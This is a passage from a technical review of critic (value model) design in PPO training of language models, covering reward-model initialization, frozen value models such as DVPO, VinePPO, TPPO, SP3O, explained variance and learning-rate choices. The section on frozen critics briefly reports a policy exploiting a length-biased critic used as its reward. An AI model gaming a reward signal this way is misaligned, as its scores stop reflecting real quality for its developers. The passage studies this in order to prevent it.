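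*Secrets of RLHF* used 7-billion-parameter models and mostly a subset of Chinese data, and did not train every run to its best result. The critic's starting point affected only numerical stability early in training. Pretraining the critic made PPO more stable, and the paper recommends it instead of gradually increasing the learning rate. Its final method starts the critic from the reward model and also trains it before PPO.

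*InternLM2 Technical Report* describes a similar procedure for a family of Chinese and English language models. The developers initialized the critic from the reward model without its output layer, then trained the critic for 50 iterations while the policy stayed frozen. Discarding the output layer removes the direct source of the low scores for unfinished answers and keeps the other layers, which may be useful.

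In their comparison, the critic that started from the reward model had a higher loss for the first few iterations of PPO. After about 20 iterations, its loss was consistently lower and the policy received more reward. The developers suggest that the loss was higher at first because scoring an answer differs from predicting a return, and lower later because this critic captured the scoring criteria better. One would expect this result if the reward model's layers are useful but its outputs for unfinished answers are poor. But the extra reward came from the reward model that the policy was training against, so it does not show that people would prefer the answers.

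*Tulu 3* compared two starting points for the critic on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, using a program to check the answers. The policy started from a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The critic started from either that same model or a general reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers. *Tulu 3* tried six KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 with each starting point. Starting the critic from the reward model gave the highest GSM8K score and higher average scores over all the tests.

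A reward model can therefore be a good starting point for the critic even when it does not supply the reward. In VC-PPO, a critic started this way failed, although $\lambda$ was 0.95 in both experiments. *Tulu 3* limited GSM8K answers to 1,024 tokens, while Yuan and colleagues allowed 8,000 or more. *Tulu 3* also used a KL penalty, which would have resisted a sudden change in length. Neither experiment varied these settings, so either could explain the different results.

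In the final *Tulu 3* models, the critic still started from the reward model. The 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 84.3% to 87.6% during reinforcement learning, and its average over all tests rose from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score stayed at 93.5%. These figures reflect the whole of reinforcement learning, so they do not isolate the effect of the critic's starting point.

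### Training the reward model on unfinished answers

The reward model would be a better start if its outputs for unfinished answers were already predictions of the final score. Nikulkov trains it that way. To the usual loss on pairs of answers he adds two penalties for each answer:

$$L_{\text{ahead}} = \sum_k \big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_k \big(r_{k-1} - \text{sg}[r_k]\big)^2.$$

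Here $r_k$ is the output after token $k$, $r_K$ is the output after the last token, and $\text{sg}$ is a stop-gradient that holds the target fixed. The first penalty pulls every output towards $r_K$, as a critic's loss does at $\lambda = 1$. The second pulls each output towards the next one, as a critic's loss does at $\lambda = 0$. Neither requires new labels or another network.

For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy halfway through an answer rose from 60.1% to 88.7%, while accuracy on complete answers changed from 93.2% to 93.6%. The first half of an answer therefore contained much of the information needed to predict which answer was better, but after ordinary training the model's outputs did not reflect it. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy halfway through an answer rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%.

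In one example, a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers has 10 in place of 8. The new model's output drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct numbers follow, while the ordinary reward model's outputs are noisy throughout.

In PPO, the reward model can provide both the score and the values. Nikulkov reports 27% lower peak GPU memory and 19% shorter training steps, with answers of matching quality. He found that even a frozen copy of the reward model can work as the critic. But the reward model learns from the answers in its training data, so its predictions reflect how the writers of those answers would continue rather than how the current policy would.

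### Replacing the reward model with a frozen value model

In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues go further and drop the reward model from PPO. Their method, decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO), trains a value model once, freezes it and uses it to train the policy.

Ordinary RLHF collects no new human judgements during PPO. The reward model depends only on the human comparisons it was trained on, and the critic learns from the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues therefore conclude that training a reward model and then a critic is "informationally equivalent" to training a value model directly on the same comparisons.

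They support this with a lemma. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the average return when policy $\pi$ chooses token $a$ after text $s$ and then writes the rest. Let $\tilde Q^R$ be the estimate derived from the reward model and $Q_\psi$ the one from the pretrained value model. If

$$|\tilde Q^R - Q^\pi| \le \epsilon_Q \quad\text{and}\quad |Q_\psi - Q^\pi| \le \epsilon_Q,$$

then the policy gradients from the two estimates differ by an amount that shrinks to zero as the errors in the reward and value models shrink.

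The lemma is correct, since two estimates that are both close to $Q^\pi$ must be close to each other. But it assumes the point in dispute, which is whether a frozen model can stay close to $Q^\pi$ while $\pi$ changes. The reward model's scores on new answers contain no new information about what people prefer, but they do contain information about how the current policy finishes its answers, and an ordinary critic learns from it.

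Part of Huang and colleagues' answer is that the reward for an open-ended answer hardly depends on which policy wrote it. That is true of a finished answer, but the value of an unfinished one depends on how well the policy can complete it. Suppose a policy can attack a problem by method A or method B, and in the data used to train the value model, A succeeded 30% of the time and B 60%. If the policy improves until it succeeds with A 90% of the time, a value model that still predicts 0.3 and 0.6 will steer it towards B, which is now the worse method.

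To reduce this problem, DVPO gives the value model a sample of the policy's other answers as extra input, so that its predictions can depend on the kind of policy it is evaluating. But the paper later describes the same model as "policy-agnostic" and presents this as a strength. The two descriptions can't both fully hold. The model's predictions can't adapt to the policy without the extra input, and even with it, the model still has to generalize to policies that may be unlike any in its data.

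The value model trains first, starting from the supervised model and learning from several language models' answers to UltraFeedback prompts. Its target at each token is the reward plus its own value prediction at the next token, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. The value model is then frozen, and the policy trains with PPO's clipped objective, using the value model's output at each token as that token's advantage.

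The table compares DVPO with PPO on three benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10, and the other two scores are win rates in percent. Each cell gives the PPO score, then the DVPO score.

| Policy's starting model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 5.33 / 5.73 | 13.5 / 15.1 | 11.5 / 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 4.98 / 5.01 | 11.7 / 11.8 | 11.1 / 11.3 |
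| Mistral 7B Instruct | 6.55 / 6.79 | 19.4 / 24.7 | 19.6 / 27.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.55 / 7.72 | 36.3 / 39.2 | 35.0 / 42.6 |

DVPO scored higher every time, though the differences for the supervised 8-billion-parameter model are too small to mean much. The largest gains came with the instruction-tuned models. In those runs, an existing reward model scored the answers the value model learned from, so DVPO still needed a reward model before PPO began. Huang and colleagues also trained a value model without one by labelling preferred answers 1 and rejected answers −1. It ranked answers about as accurately as the value model trained with a reward model, at 67% compared with 64%.

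They also report that, with Llama 3 8B, their value model gave the better UltraFeedback answer the higher value 68.1% of the time, compared with 60.6% for PPO's critic. This is a poor test of a critic because PPO's critic learns to predict the current policy's returns, while the UltraFeedback answers come from other models. A fairer test would compare each model's predictions with the policy's returns at several points during training.

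DVPO's savings are easier to establish. It trains one network instead of two and keeps three models in memory instead of four. By the earlier memory count, its weights and optimizer state take as much memory as those of PPO with a value head. The measurements below are per GPU on an eight-GPU machine.

| Policy | Memory, PPO | Memory, DVPO | Time per step, PPO | Time per step, DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
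| 3 billion | 41.4 GB | 27.5 GB (−34%) | 23 s | 13 s (−43%) |
| 8 billion | 79.0 GB | 60.5 GB (−23%) | 70 s | 48 s (−32%) |

Huang and colleagues claim that DVPO uses 30% to 40% less memory than PPO, but the savings were smaller with the larger model. DVPO also needed fewer training steps. With the 8-billion-parameter model, its reward peaked after about 800 steps, compared with about 1,250 for PPO.

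They acknowledge that a frozen value model does not adapt to the policy and may fail if conditions change a lot. They suggest occasionally retraining it on new comparisons. That would help with new human judgements, but to keep up with the policy, the model would also need recent answers from the policy itself.

The policy can also learn to exploit a frozen value model. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) froze a critic from a PPO run on math problems and used its adjusted predictions as the only reward for further training. The critic's scores were biased by answer length. With these scores as a continuous reward, the policy first overtook one trained with the real reward and then lost its gain. Correcting the bias and reducing each score to one of two values prevented the decline.

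The same risk applies to DVPO, because no separate score corrects the value model during PPO. In ordinary PPO with $\lambda$ near 1, the reward model's score still strongly affects the advantages. Freezing the critic is therefore safer when the score is still used to compute the advantages than when the value model replaces it.

### When a program checks the answers

Training on math or code often uses a program to check answers, so there may be no reward model to copy into the critic. *Tulu 3* initialized its critic from a reward model trained on general preferences, which requires an extra training run if the developer doesn't already have such a model. A more direct option is to copy the policy's starting model and add a value head, as NVIDIA does in its NeMo RL example.

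With this option, separate networks lose the advantage described at the start of this section, because a value head and a separate critic begin with the same layers and neither has been trained on rewards. The other arguments for separate networks still apply.

Researchers who start from a copy of the policy usually train the critic before its predictions affect the policy. *Le Critique* describes only 20 steps of this training, yet its critics could outperform the average score of several answers when they also received useful information that the policy lacked. *T1* (2026), which trains agents for long tasks in a computer terminal, used a full pass over a separate set of tasks.

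*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) roughly indicates how much the starting weights matter after such training. Its critic is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a value. The critic's mean squared error was 0.056 when it went straight from the base model to value pretraining, and 0.051 when it first trained on example judgements. The examples mainly made the length of its reasoning more stable.

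The answers used for pretraining may matter too. A critic trained only on the initial policy's answers fits that policy and may adapt slowly as the policy improves. *Le Critique* suggests adding answers from other policies and reusing the resulting critic in many runs, which would spread the pretraining compute across them. Shen and colleagues found that a critic pretrained on policies of different strengths predicted returns better early in PPO. Its advantage over the other critic shrank as PPO continued, and the two had also trained on different amounts of data.

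## How a separate critic is kept accurate and stable

Giving the critic its own weights stops the value loss from changing the policy's backbone, but the critic still affects the policy through the advantages. Changing the value-loss coefficient does little to improve a separate critic, because Adam cancels most of its effect. Developers instead adjust the critic's learning rate, the number of passes it makes over each batch, its gradient-clipping threshold, how long it trains before PPO, and when in each step the program reads its predictions.

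### Checking critics against sampled continuations

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a critic's predictions come close to the true values by estimating those values without a critic. From a chosen point in an answer, the policy generates several independent continuations, and their average score is an unbiased estimate of the value at that point. On the MATH dataset, with the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeekMath, the PPO critic's predictions were biased, unlike the sampled averages. VinePPO therefore drops the critic and computes advantages from the averages.

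The drawback is that the policy has to write many continuations at every point where the program needs a value. If the true value is 0.5 and answers score 0 or 1, averaging 16 continuations gives a standard error of 0.125, and averaging 128 gives 0.044.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, ran a similar check on Qwen3-8B-Base at five checkpoints during training. They estimated the value at nine points in each answer by sampling 128 continuations from each point, for a total of 5.9 million across the two kinds of critic they compared. They checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the sampled value between neighbouring points. The PPO critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, which is no better than chance. In one answer, the policy wrongly gave x = 0 as the only solution. At that step, the sampled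 value fell by 0.99 while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

Sampling noise makes this test harsher. The test counts every change in the sampled value, however small, and even a perfect critic could not predict the direction of changes that are pure noise. At the last checkpoint, about a third of the changes were smaller than one standard error. However, noise would only pull the score towards 50%, not below it.

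### How prediction errors reach the policy

At $\lambda = 1$, a prediction that is too high by $e$ lowers the token's advantage by $e$. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, derive the effect on the policy gradient for a batch:

$$\Delta g = -\,\overline{z_t\,e_t}, \qquad z_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where the bar is an average over the batch. The average of $z_t$ over all the tokens the policy might have chosen is zero, which is why such errors cancel over many samples. They do not cancel in a single batch. Suppose tokens A and B are equally likely and both lead to a reward of 0.5, and the critic predicts 0.7. Both have a true advantage of 0 but get −0.2. If the batch happens to contain A three times and B once, the update lowers A's probability, although A is no worse than B.

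Li and colleagues split the critic's error into its average over the whole answer and the deviations from that average. The average error strengthens or weakens the update for the entire answer, while the deviations shift credit between its tokens. They add that the argument that errors cancel applies only to the gradient at the policy that wrote the answers. When PPO takes several steps on a batch, errors can also change which tokens its clipping leaves out.

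### Explained variance

Sampling continuations throughout a run would be too expensive, so developers usually monitor the critic with explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}[G - V]}{\text{Var}[G]}.$$

A critic with explained variance below 0 adds noise to the advantages instead of removing it. Explained variance takes little compute to measure, but it depends on the variance of the returns as well as on the critic. If the critic's errors have a variance of 0.4, explained variance is −0.6 when half the answers score 1 and the rest score 0, and about −39 when only 1% score 1.

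A critic can also have high explained variance without being able to tell good steps from bad ones. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.9 or 0.1 at every token, depending only on the prompt, has an explained variance of 0.64. In Shen and colleagues' runs with a 35-billion-parameter model, explained variance near the end was 0.37 with eight answers per prompt and 0.67 with one, yet the two policies scored almost the same on benchmarks (80.5 and 80.9). One likely reason for the gap in explained variance is that the run with eight answers discarded every prompt whose answers were all right or all wrong, and those prompts have the easiest returns to predict.

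### Learning rates, passes and clipping

In 2022, the critic for the largest InstructGPT model trained with a learning rate at most about twice those tried for the policy. The 2026 runs use larger ratios of critic to policy learning rate.

| Source | Policy's parameters | Policy's learning rate | Critic's learning rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T1* | 122 billion | $10^{-6}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 15 |
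| Shen and colleagues | 1.5 to 397 billion | $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5 |
| Li and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion | $10^{-6}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 4 |
| Wang and colleagues, math | 4 and 8 billion | $10^{-6}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 4 |
| Wang and colleagues, coding | 9 billion | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 10 |

Shen and colleagues cite the theory of two-timescale actor-critic learning, in which the critic adapts so much faster than the policy that the policy barely changes between critic updates. A higher learning rate is also less risky for the critic than for the policy, because the critic fits a supervised target and can correct a bad step on the next batch.

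*T1* has the largest learning-rate ratio. Its introduction gives the ratio as 30, but the learning rates in its description of the critic give 15. The critic is a second copy of the 122-billion-parameter policy with a value head, and the two networks run alternately on the same GPUs. The developers chose the ratio after tests on a 27-billion-parameter model, where increasing it from 10 to 20 raised explained variance from −39 to +0.11.

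Even after that rise, an explained variance of 0.11 is barely better than a constant prediction. The developers also report that with a higher critic learning rate, the first positive value came at step 30 instead of step 50. If both statements describe the same runs, a reading taken between those steps would show a large gap that later closed, so the figures are evidence that the critic learned faster, not that it ended up more accurate. The reward stayed flat at every ratio they tried. They concluded that the tasks were the bottleneck, because even a critic that predicts returns well cannot reveal partial progress that the reward doesn't measure.

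Shen and colleagues also train the critic for two passes over each batch and the policy for one, which resembles the extra value training in Phasic Policy Gradient. They did not vary the number of passes or the learning-rate ratio, so support for both choices comes from theory and from the success of the whole recipe. During value pretraining of the 35-billion-parameter model, they tested how to initialize the value head and where to clip its gradient. Here $H$, the length of the hidden state, is 2,048.

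| Setting varied | Value | Value loss, first 20 steps | Value loss, last 20 steps | Steps clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the head's initial weights | $1/(H+1)$ | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.3% |
| | 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 2.0% |
| | $0.1/(H+1)$ | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.8% |
| | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 26.3% |
| Clipping threshold | 10 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 12.5% |
| | 1 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 99.7% |
| | none | 0.39 | 0.20 | – |

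The two halves of the table use different training data, so only rows within the same half are comparable. Large initial weights hurt early in pretraining because they make the first predictions more random, but most of the difference disappeared by the end. Shen and colleagues raised the clipping threshold to 10 to keep the new head's much larger gradient from shrinking the backbone's, but the threshold did not affect the loss, so the change may be unnecessary.

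With the full recipe, the 35-billion-parameter model averaged 80.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 76.4 for a modern version of GRPO. On five benchmarks, the 397-billion-parameter model averaged 87.3, compared with 85.1. Each training step took 27% to 40% longer. At 35 billion parameters, part of the gain came from using the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty before generating answers. Without that selection, the best score was 79.0.

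### Warm-up and update order

*T1* warmed up the critic by running PPO on a pool of 14,601 terminal tasks and keeping only the critic. It then loaded the critic's weights into the main run and recalibrated the critic on two batches. Explained variance in the main run never fell below 0 and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run with an untrained critic, explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps.

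Besides the warm-up, those two runs differed in their scoring and their pool of tasks. The earlier run scored each task as a pass or a fail, while the main run divided the number of checks passed by 20. Tasks had a median of 4 checks and a maximum of about 35, so the main run's critic could have predicted much of the variation in returns by estimating the number of checks from the instructions. The warm-up probably helped, as value pretraining did in VC-PPO, but the comparison can't show by how much.

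The warm-up data also matter. Shen and colleagues found that only 5.0% of the initial policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 policy updates. A critic pretrained only on the initial policy's answers may therefore learn that long answers are usually wrong, just before the policy learns to write correct ones. In the comparison described earlier, the critic pretrained on answers from several policies led to a final average of 80.78, compared with 79.86 for the other critic, but it had trained on nearly ten times as many tokens.

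Once PPO begins, the program also has to compute each step's advantages from the predictions the critic made before that step's update. The updated predictions already reflect how each answer turned out, so using them would bias the policy gradient, as happened when POISE predicted an answer's baseline from the answer itself. The program can update either network first as long as it saves the old predictions. *T1*, for example, updates the critic before the policy in each step but uses the critic's earlier predictions.

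In *T1*, PPO training raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in a Linux terminal. A GRPO run with the same reward and computing budget scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps. The PPO run lasted about 110 steps, so the comparison is weak evidence that the critic caused the higher score.

### Value flattening

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on math problems and compared the critic's predictions with values averaged over 128 to 256 sampled continuations. The sampled values often changed sharply from one step of the reasoning to the next, while the critic's predictions hardly changed. They call this *value flattening*. As training went on, the critic became better at telling good answers from bad ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer.

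They propose two causes. With a single score $R$ at the end and $\lambda = 1$, every position in an answer has the same target, and the value loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The second part is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so the loss penalizes any variation. In the three-token example near the start, the correct values were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the answer scored 1. Predicting those values gives a loss of 0.150, of which 0.016 is the variance term. Predicting their average, 0.633, at all three positions would lower the loss to 0.134.

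This can't be the whole explanation, because other answers pass through the same positions and fail. Over all the answers that reach the third position, predicting 0.8 gives a mean squared error of 0.16, and predicting 0.633 gives 0.19. Wang and colleagues derive the general result that the true values minimize the average squared error. The penalty can therefore flatten the critic's predictions only when the critic has too little data to learn how positions differ. That may well be usual, since a long answer soon reaches text that no other answer contains.

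The other proposed cause is that neighbouring positions produce nearly the same update. The value head's gradient is the error times the hidden state, and two positions one token apart have almost the same hidden state. Li and colleagues found that the critic's gradients became less similar as positions moved further apart. Thousands of similar updates from one answer can make nearby predictions more alike.

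The proposed remedy, SP3O, changes PPO only by applying the value loss at just three positions in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Answers of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth, at 95%. The critic still predicts a value at every token. Measured against sampled values, its squared error was lower than the PPO critic's by 36% at the 30% position, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on seven math benchmarks.

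| Positions with a value loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| every token (PPO) | 37.6% |
| three at random | 36.6% |
| 20%, 50%, 80% | 44.7% |
| 30%, 60%, 90% | 44.1% |
| 30%, 60%, 90%, and 95% in long answers | 45.6% |

The variance penalty doesn't easily explain the result for random positions. Three random positions reduce the number of penalized predictions as much as three fixed ones, yet the policy did slightly worse than with PPO. The explanation based on similar updates fits better because random positions sometimes fall close together, though it is surprising that this would eliminate the entire gain. Covering the end of the answer also mattered, since 18.3% of the output was repetitive without the fourth position and 1.1% was with it.

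### Building values from token-by-token changes

Wang and colleagues change the form of the critic's output instead of the positions where it trains. When answers score 0 or 1, a value $V$ is a probability of success, and its log-odds are $\log\big(V/(1-V)\big)$. Bayes' rule gives the change in log-odds when the policy adds a token:

$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\,V(s_t) = \log\frac{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}.$$

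In the three-token example, the value rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.8, so the odds of success rise from 1 to 1.5 and then to 4. The first token is therefore 1.5 times as common in successful answers as in failed ones, and the second is about 2.7 times as common.

An ordinary critic computes each value afresh. The critic in Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) outputs one number $f$ per position, adds up the numbers so far, and turns the total into a probability:

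$$V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \le t} f(s_i)\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The critic trains on the final outcome with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities. Each number it outputs affects every later value, so that number's gradient sums the errors from its position to the end of the answer. Numbers at different positions therefore get different training signals, even though the outcome is the same.

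The table compares PPO with both modified critics, using average accuracy on seven math benchmarks.

| Source | Model | PPO | GRPO | PPO with the modified critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (SP3O) | Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Wang and colleagues (TPPO) | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6% | 35.4% | 41.6% |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5% | 38.5% | 45.9% |

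The gains depend heavily on the PPO baseline used for comparison. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues' ordinary PPO scored higher than Wang and colleagues' TPPO. The training problems, settings and some details of the tests differed, so these scores can't be used to rank the methods, but part of each gain might disappear with a better-tuned baseline. On coding tasks with a 9-billion-parameter model, TPPO averaged 7.0 points higher than PPO.

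Wang and colleagues also trained different critics on the same fixed policy, which is the most controlled test of accuracy. The ordinary critic predicted the direction of value changes correctly 50.5% of the time with squared error and 50.7% with cross-entropy, compared with 52.7% for TPPO's critic. This two-point improvement is small compared with the gain of seven or eight points in the policy's scores. The improvement may grow during joint training, where TPPO's critic led by 3.9 to 6.8 points from the second checkpoint on, but there the critics judged answers from different policies.

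They report a much bigger improvement, of 15 to 20 percentage points, in how often the advantages have the same sign as advantages computed from sampled values. This probably doesn't reflect a better critic, because with scores of 0 or 1 and predictions in between, every success has a positive advantage and every failure a negative one, whatever the critic predicts. The signs disagree mainly at points where all 128 continuations scored the same as the answer itself, since the sampled advantage there is exactly 0, which counts as a disagreement. PPO's policy seems to have had more such points, because fewer of its sampled values changed from one point to the next. At each checkpoint, the gap between the methods in the share of values that changed is within two percentage points of the reported improvement.

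In the ablations, an ordinary critic with cross-entropy did better than PPO but worse than TPPO. TPPO with squared error deteriorated early, so the summed output helped only when combined with cross-entropy.

### Changing what the critic trains on and reads

Some instability comes from the choice of training answers. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trace one failure to discarding answers that exceed the length limit. Suppose a policy finishes half of its answers to a prompt in time, 80% of the finished ones are correct, and truncated answers score 0. The true value is 0.4. If neither network trains on the truncated answers, the critic learns 0.8, finished answers get an average advantage of 0, and the update doesn't make finishing more likely. Zhou and colleagues exclude truncated answers only from the policy's training. The critic then learns 0.4, and finished answers get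 an average advantage of 0.4.

They also found that prompts with very noisy returns can dominate the critic's updates, so they divide each prompt's value loss by the standard deviation of its returns. Somewhat smaller mini-batches for the critic also help. When one extreme answer triggers gradient clipping, it shrinks the contribution of every other answer in its mini-batch, so a smaller mini-batch means fewer answers are affected.

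In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) keep the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards, which would have ruled out the prediction of 1.2 in the earlier example. They train the critic on the observed return, as decoupled GAE does. Since the critic is needed only during training, they can also give it a reference answer or a grading rubric that the policy does not receive. With one answer per prompt, their method matched or beat a method that compares several answers, on models of up to 30 billion parameters.

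In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) accept that the critic will be wrong on some problems, so they use it for each problem only once it is accurate enough on that one. They assign credit to blocks of 10,000 tokens instead of single tokens, so that the critic evaluates a meaningful piece of work each time. When the policy has already solved a problem, the critic gets that solution as a reference.

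### Which remedies work with a shared network

Several of these remedies need two networks only because, with a shared backbone, the critic's extra training would also change the policy. A stop-gradient prevents this, but the critic can then train only its head.

| Remedy | Value head on a backbone that both losses train | Value head behind a stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate for the critic | for the head only | yes |
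| More passes for the critic | also changes the policy | yes |
| Separate clipping threshold | needs a separate backward pass for each loss | yes |
| Training the critic before PPO | also changes the policy, unless the backbone is frozen | yes |
| Training only the critic on truncated answers | also changes the policy | yes |
| Value loss at a few positions | yes | yes |
| Summed log-odds, or predictions within the reward's range | yes | yes |
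| Reference answer as input to the critic | needs a second pass | needs a second pass |

A value head that reads the policy's hidden state has no access to a reference answer unless the backbone reads it too, in which case the policy can copy it. Running the backbone a second time with the reference added would avoid this, but it would give up the compute savings that made sharing attractive.

SP3O would be easy to add to a value head, but some of its benefit might be lost. Li and colleagues found that it also made the critic's hidden states more varied within each answer. A value head behind a stop-gradient can't change the hidden states, and in an ordinary shared network, changing them also changes the policy.

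Training the critic separately from the policy does not prevent flattened values or predictions that move in the wrong direction, since separate critics have shown both problems. A separate critic still has to keep up with a changing policy and learn from one score per answer.

### Checkable answers and human preferences

Most of these experiments used math, code or terminal tasks, where a program can check the result. Qi and colleagues also report better learning with rubric-based rewards, which are closer to human judgement. However, none of the 2026 experiments described here trained a critic on scores from a model of human preferences.

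Some of these remedies would need changes for RLHF with a reward model. TPPO assumes that every answer scores 0 or 1, so a value is the probability of scoring 1. A reward model's scores can't be read this way and can be negative, like the −3.4 for a supervised summary in Hugging Face's reproduction. To keep predictions within the reward's range, a developer would first have to set that range by clipping the scores. Li and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero. With a penalty at each token, positions in the same answer would no longer have exactly the same target.

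Flattening may also be milder in classic RLHF, because a 48-token summary has far fewer near-identical positions than an 8,000-token answer. Warm-up, a higher learning rate for the critic, and saved predictions don't depend on the kind of reward, and the RLHF runs described earlier include examples of the first two.
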